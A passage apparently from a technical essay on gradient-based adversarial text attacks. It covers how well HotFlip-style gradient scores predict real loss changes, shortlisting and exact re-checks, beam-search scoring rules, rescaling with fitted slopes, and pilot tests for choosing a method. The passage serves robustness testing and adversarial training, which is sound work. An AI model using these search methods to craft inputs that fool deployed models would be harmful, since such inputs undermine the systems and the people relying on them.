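Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for selecting every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average real value of the selected candidates falls back to the overall average if the errors have much heavier tails than the real values. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and the real values have no upper limit, the average for the selected candidates grows without limit.

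Both results assume that errors are independent of real values, but linearisation errors often aren't. In the two-class example, the edits that do the most damage also have the largest errors. Gui and colleagues show that one kind of dependence can be worse than heavy tails. If errors vary most among the candidates with the lowest real values, even normally distributed errors can make the top-scored candidate worse than a random one. In one of their simulations, selection got worse as the number of candidates increased, even though the score's rank accuracy was 0.83.

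An exact re-check prevents most of this harm, because it replaces an edit whose score is spuriously high with any shortlisted edit that does more damage. It can't recover good edits that score too low to make the shortlist. If the gradient consistently underestimates certain tokens, as Cardoso and colleagues' punctuation results suggest, those tokens will repeatedly be left off the shortlist. Reserving some places for random edits gives them a chance of being checked. With ρ = 0.63, replacing ten of the 50 top-scored edits with random ones weakens the chosen edit by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

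Candidates can also share errors. If the gradient overestimates the importance of one position in a text, every replacement at that position may score too highly, and the shortlist may contain little else. A re-check of 50 such edits would have less variety to choose from than a re-check of 50 independent ones.

### When the size of the score matters

An attacker who only wants the best edit to one text can ignore variance shrinkage, because choosing the highest score depends only on ranks. Other uses of the score depend on its scale.

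In the two-class example, a tester who used the stronger edit's score of 0.285 as a forecast of the damage would make the model look about ten times safer than it is.

The same edit would make a search stop too early if its stopping rule used predicted losses. A search that stops when no remaining edit is predicted to add at least 0.5 to the loss would stop immediately and miss this edit, which adds 3.000. A rule based on real losses, such as stopping when the best re-checked edit adds less than 0.5, doesn't have this problem.

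Comparing texts also requires scores on a common scale. Suppose the best edit to text A scores 0.3 and the best edit to text B scores 0.5, but the real change is ten times the score in A and twice the score in B. The real changes are then 3.0 and 1.0, so a tester who used the scores to decide which text is more vulnerable would choose the wrong one, even if the scores ranked the edits within each text perfectly.

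### Adding scores to real losses

Scale also matters in the beam search that Ebrahimi and colleagues used for their hardest translation attack, which ranks candidates by

real loss after the edits made so far + gradient score of the next edit

Using the real loss takes no extra computation, because the forward pass needed for the gradient already calculates it. But the rule adds this loss to the gradient's estimate of the next edit's effect. That estimate may be much too small, so the rule can give the next edit too little weight.

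Take a search that keeps only one version at each step. It has two partly edited versions of a text, and every gradient score is exactly one-fifth of the real loss change:

| Version | Real loss so far | Score of best next edit | Loss so far + score | Real change from next edit | Real loss after next edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

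The search keeps A, although B leads to a higher loss. The scores are in the right order, so the mistake comes only from their scale. Multiplying the scores by five before adding them gives totals of 3.0 for A and 3.3 for B, so the search keeps B.

HotFlip's older rule, which adds up the gradient scores of all the edits, would have chosen correctly here. If the original loss was 0.1, the edits made so far raised it by 1.9 in A and 1.7 in B, so their scores, a fifth of the true increases, were 0.38 and 0.34. The totals are 0.58 for A and 0.64 for B, so the rule picks B. Shrinking every score by the same factor can't change which total is larger.

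But the rule that uses real losses worked better in the translation attack, so errors that varied from edit to edit probably did more harm there than uniform shrinkage did.

### What a fitted slope can repair

A straight line fitted to a sample of exact results can put the remaining scores on the right scale. In the normal model, the best slope is ρ times the standard deviation of the real changes divided by that of the scores. Suppose the real changes and the scores both average zero, their standard deviations are 1 and 0.25 respectively, and ρ = 0.63. The slope is then 0.63 × 4 = 2.52. The top score of about 0.81 becomes a predicted change of 2.04, which matches the average real effect of the top-scored edit.

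Predictions from the fitted line are only 63% as spread out as the real changes. Multiplying the scores by four would match the spread of the real changes, but it would predict a change of 3.24 for the top-scored edit, which is 1.2 too high, because it ignores regression towards the mean. Good forecasts therefore vary somewhat less than the real changes, and a narrower histogram of scores isn't by itself a sign of bias.

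A single fitted line with a positive slope doesn't change the order of edits within a text, so the top-scored edit and the shortlist stay the same. Fitting a separate line for each text can correct comparisons between texts, as in the example of texts A and B. Fitting separate lines for insertions and replacements, or for different tokens, could change the order within a text, but each group would need its own measurements.

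With 30 randomly chosen edits, the standard error of the slope is about 23% of its value when ρ = 0.63 and about 90% when ρ = 0.2, so rescaling is less reliable when the scores predict the effects of edits poorly.

A beam search can collect data for the fit without extra model runs, because it measures the real loss of every version it keeps. But in the two-class example, the score is far too low before the model is fooled and nearly exact afterwards, so the slope may change during the search. Using one slope for all versions would exaggerate the next edit's effect on texts that already fool the model. Running the model on a few of the top-scored next edits for each version avoids this problem. With five versions and ten edits for each, this takes 50 runs per step.

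### Choosing a method

A pilot test can show which method suits a particular model. For each of several texts, the tester computes the scores, runs the model on 100 random edits and calculates the correlation between the scores and the real effects. For normal data, the standard error of a Pearson correlation is about (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 1), or 0.06 for a correlation of 0.63 and 0.10 for a correlation of 0.2. Averaging over 20 similar texts makes the estimate precise enough for most purposes. A random sample will include few of the highest-scored edits, so the tester should also run the top 50. If their real effects are much smaller than the line fitted to the random edits predicts, the highest scores are unreliable.

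The gradient score alone is enough to choose an edit if its correlation with the true effect within each text is about 0.9 or higher and the highest scores are also accurate, or if the model's structure guarantees the right order, as a hidden Markov model's does for single replacements. It can also be enough when the goal is to generate many harmful edits rather than find the worst one. For adversarial training, HotFlip flipped up to 20% of the characters in each text at once, choosing them by score from a single gradient. This lowered the success rate of a later beam-search attack from 98% to 69%, while training on random flips lowered it only to 96%. However, the attack also used gradient scores, so these results don't show how well the trained model would resist an exact search.

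When the correlation is lower and there are too many candidates to test them all, it is usually best to use the gradient to make a shortlist and then test each edit on it exactly. This also suits a tester who wants to report how much damage an edit does, because the exact test measures it. A tester choosing many edits in a row should compute a new gradient after each one and test a new shortlist.

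Path gradients are worth considering when the gradient at the original input is so uninformative that good edits rarely reach the shortlist and many candidates can share a path. When each candidate had its own path, even the batched method of Liu and colleagues saved almost nothing over exact testing. A shared path can introduce new errors, so the pilot test should compare it with the plain score before the tester relies on it.

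Direct search with real losses is better when there are few candidates, such as the 753 substitutions in a 251-letter DNA sequence or the five swaps in a six-letter word. It is also better when the pilot test finds a correlation near zero, because a gradient shortlist is then no better than a random one. If the damage depends on a combination of edits, re-checking single edits won't reveal it even if the ranking is good, so the search has to run the model on whole combinations, as EvA does for graphs.
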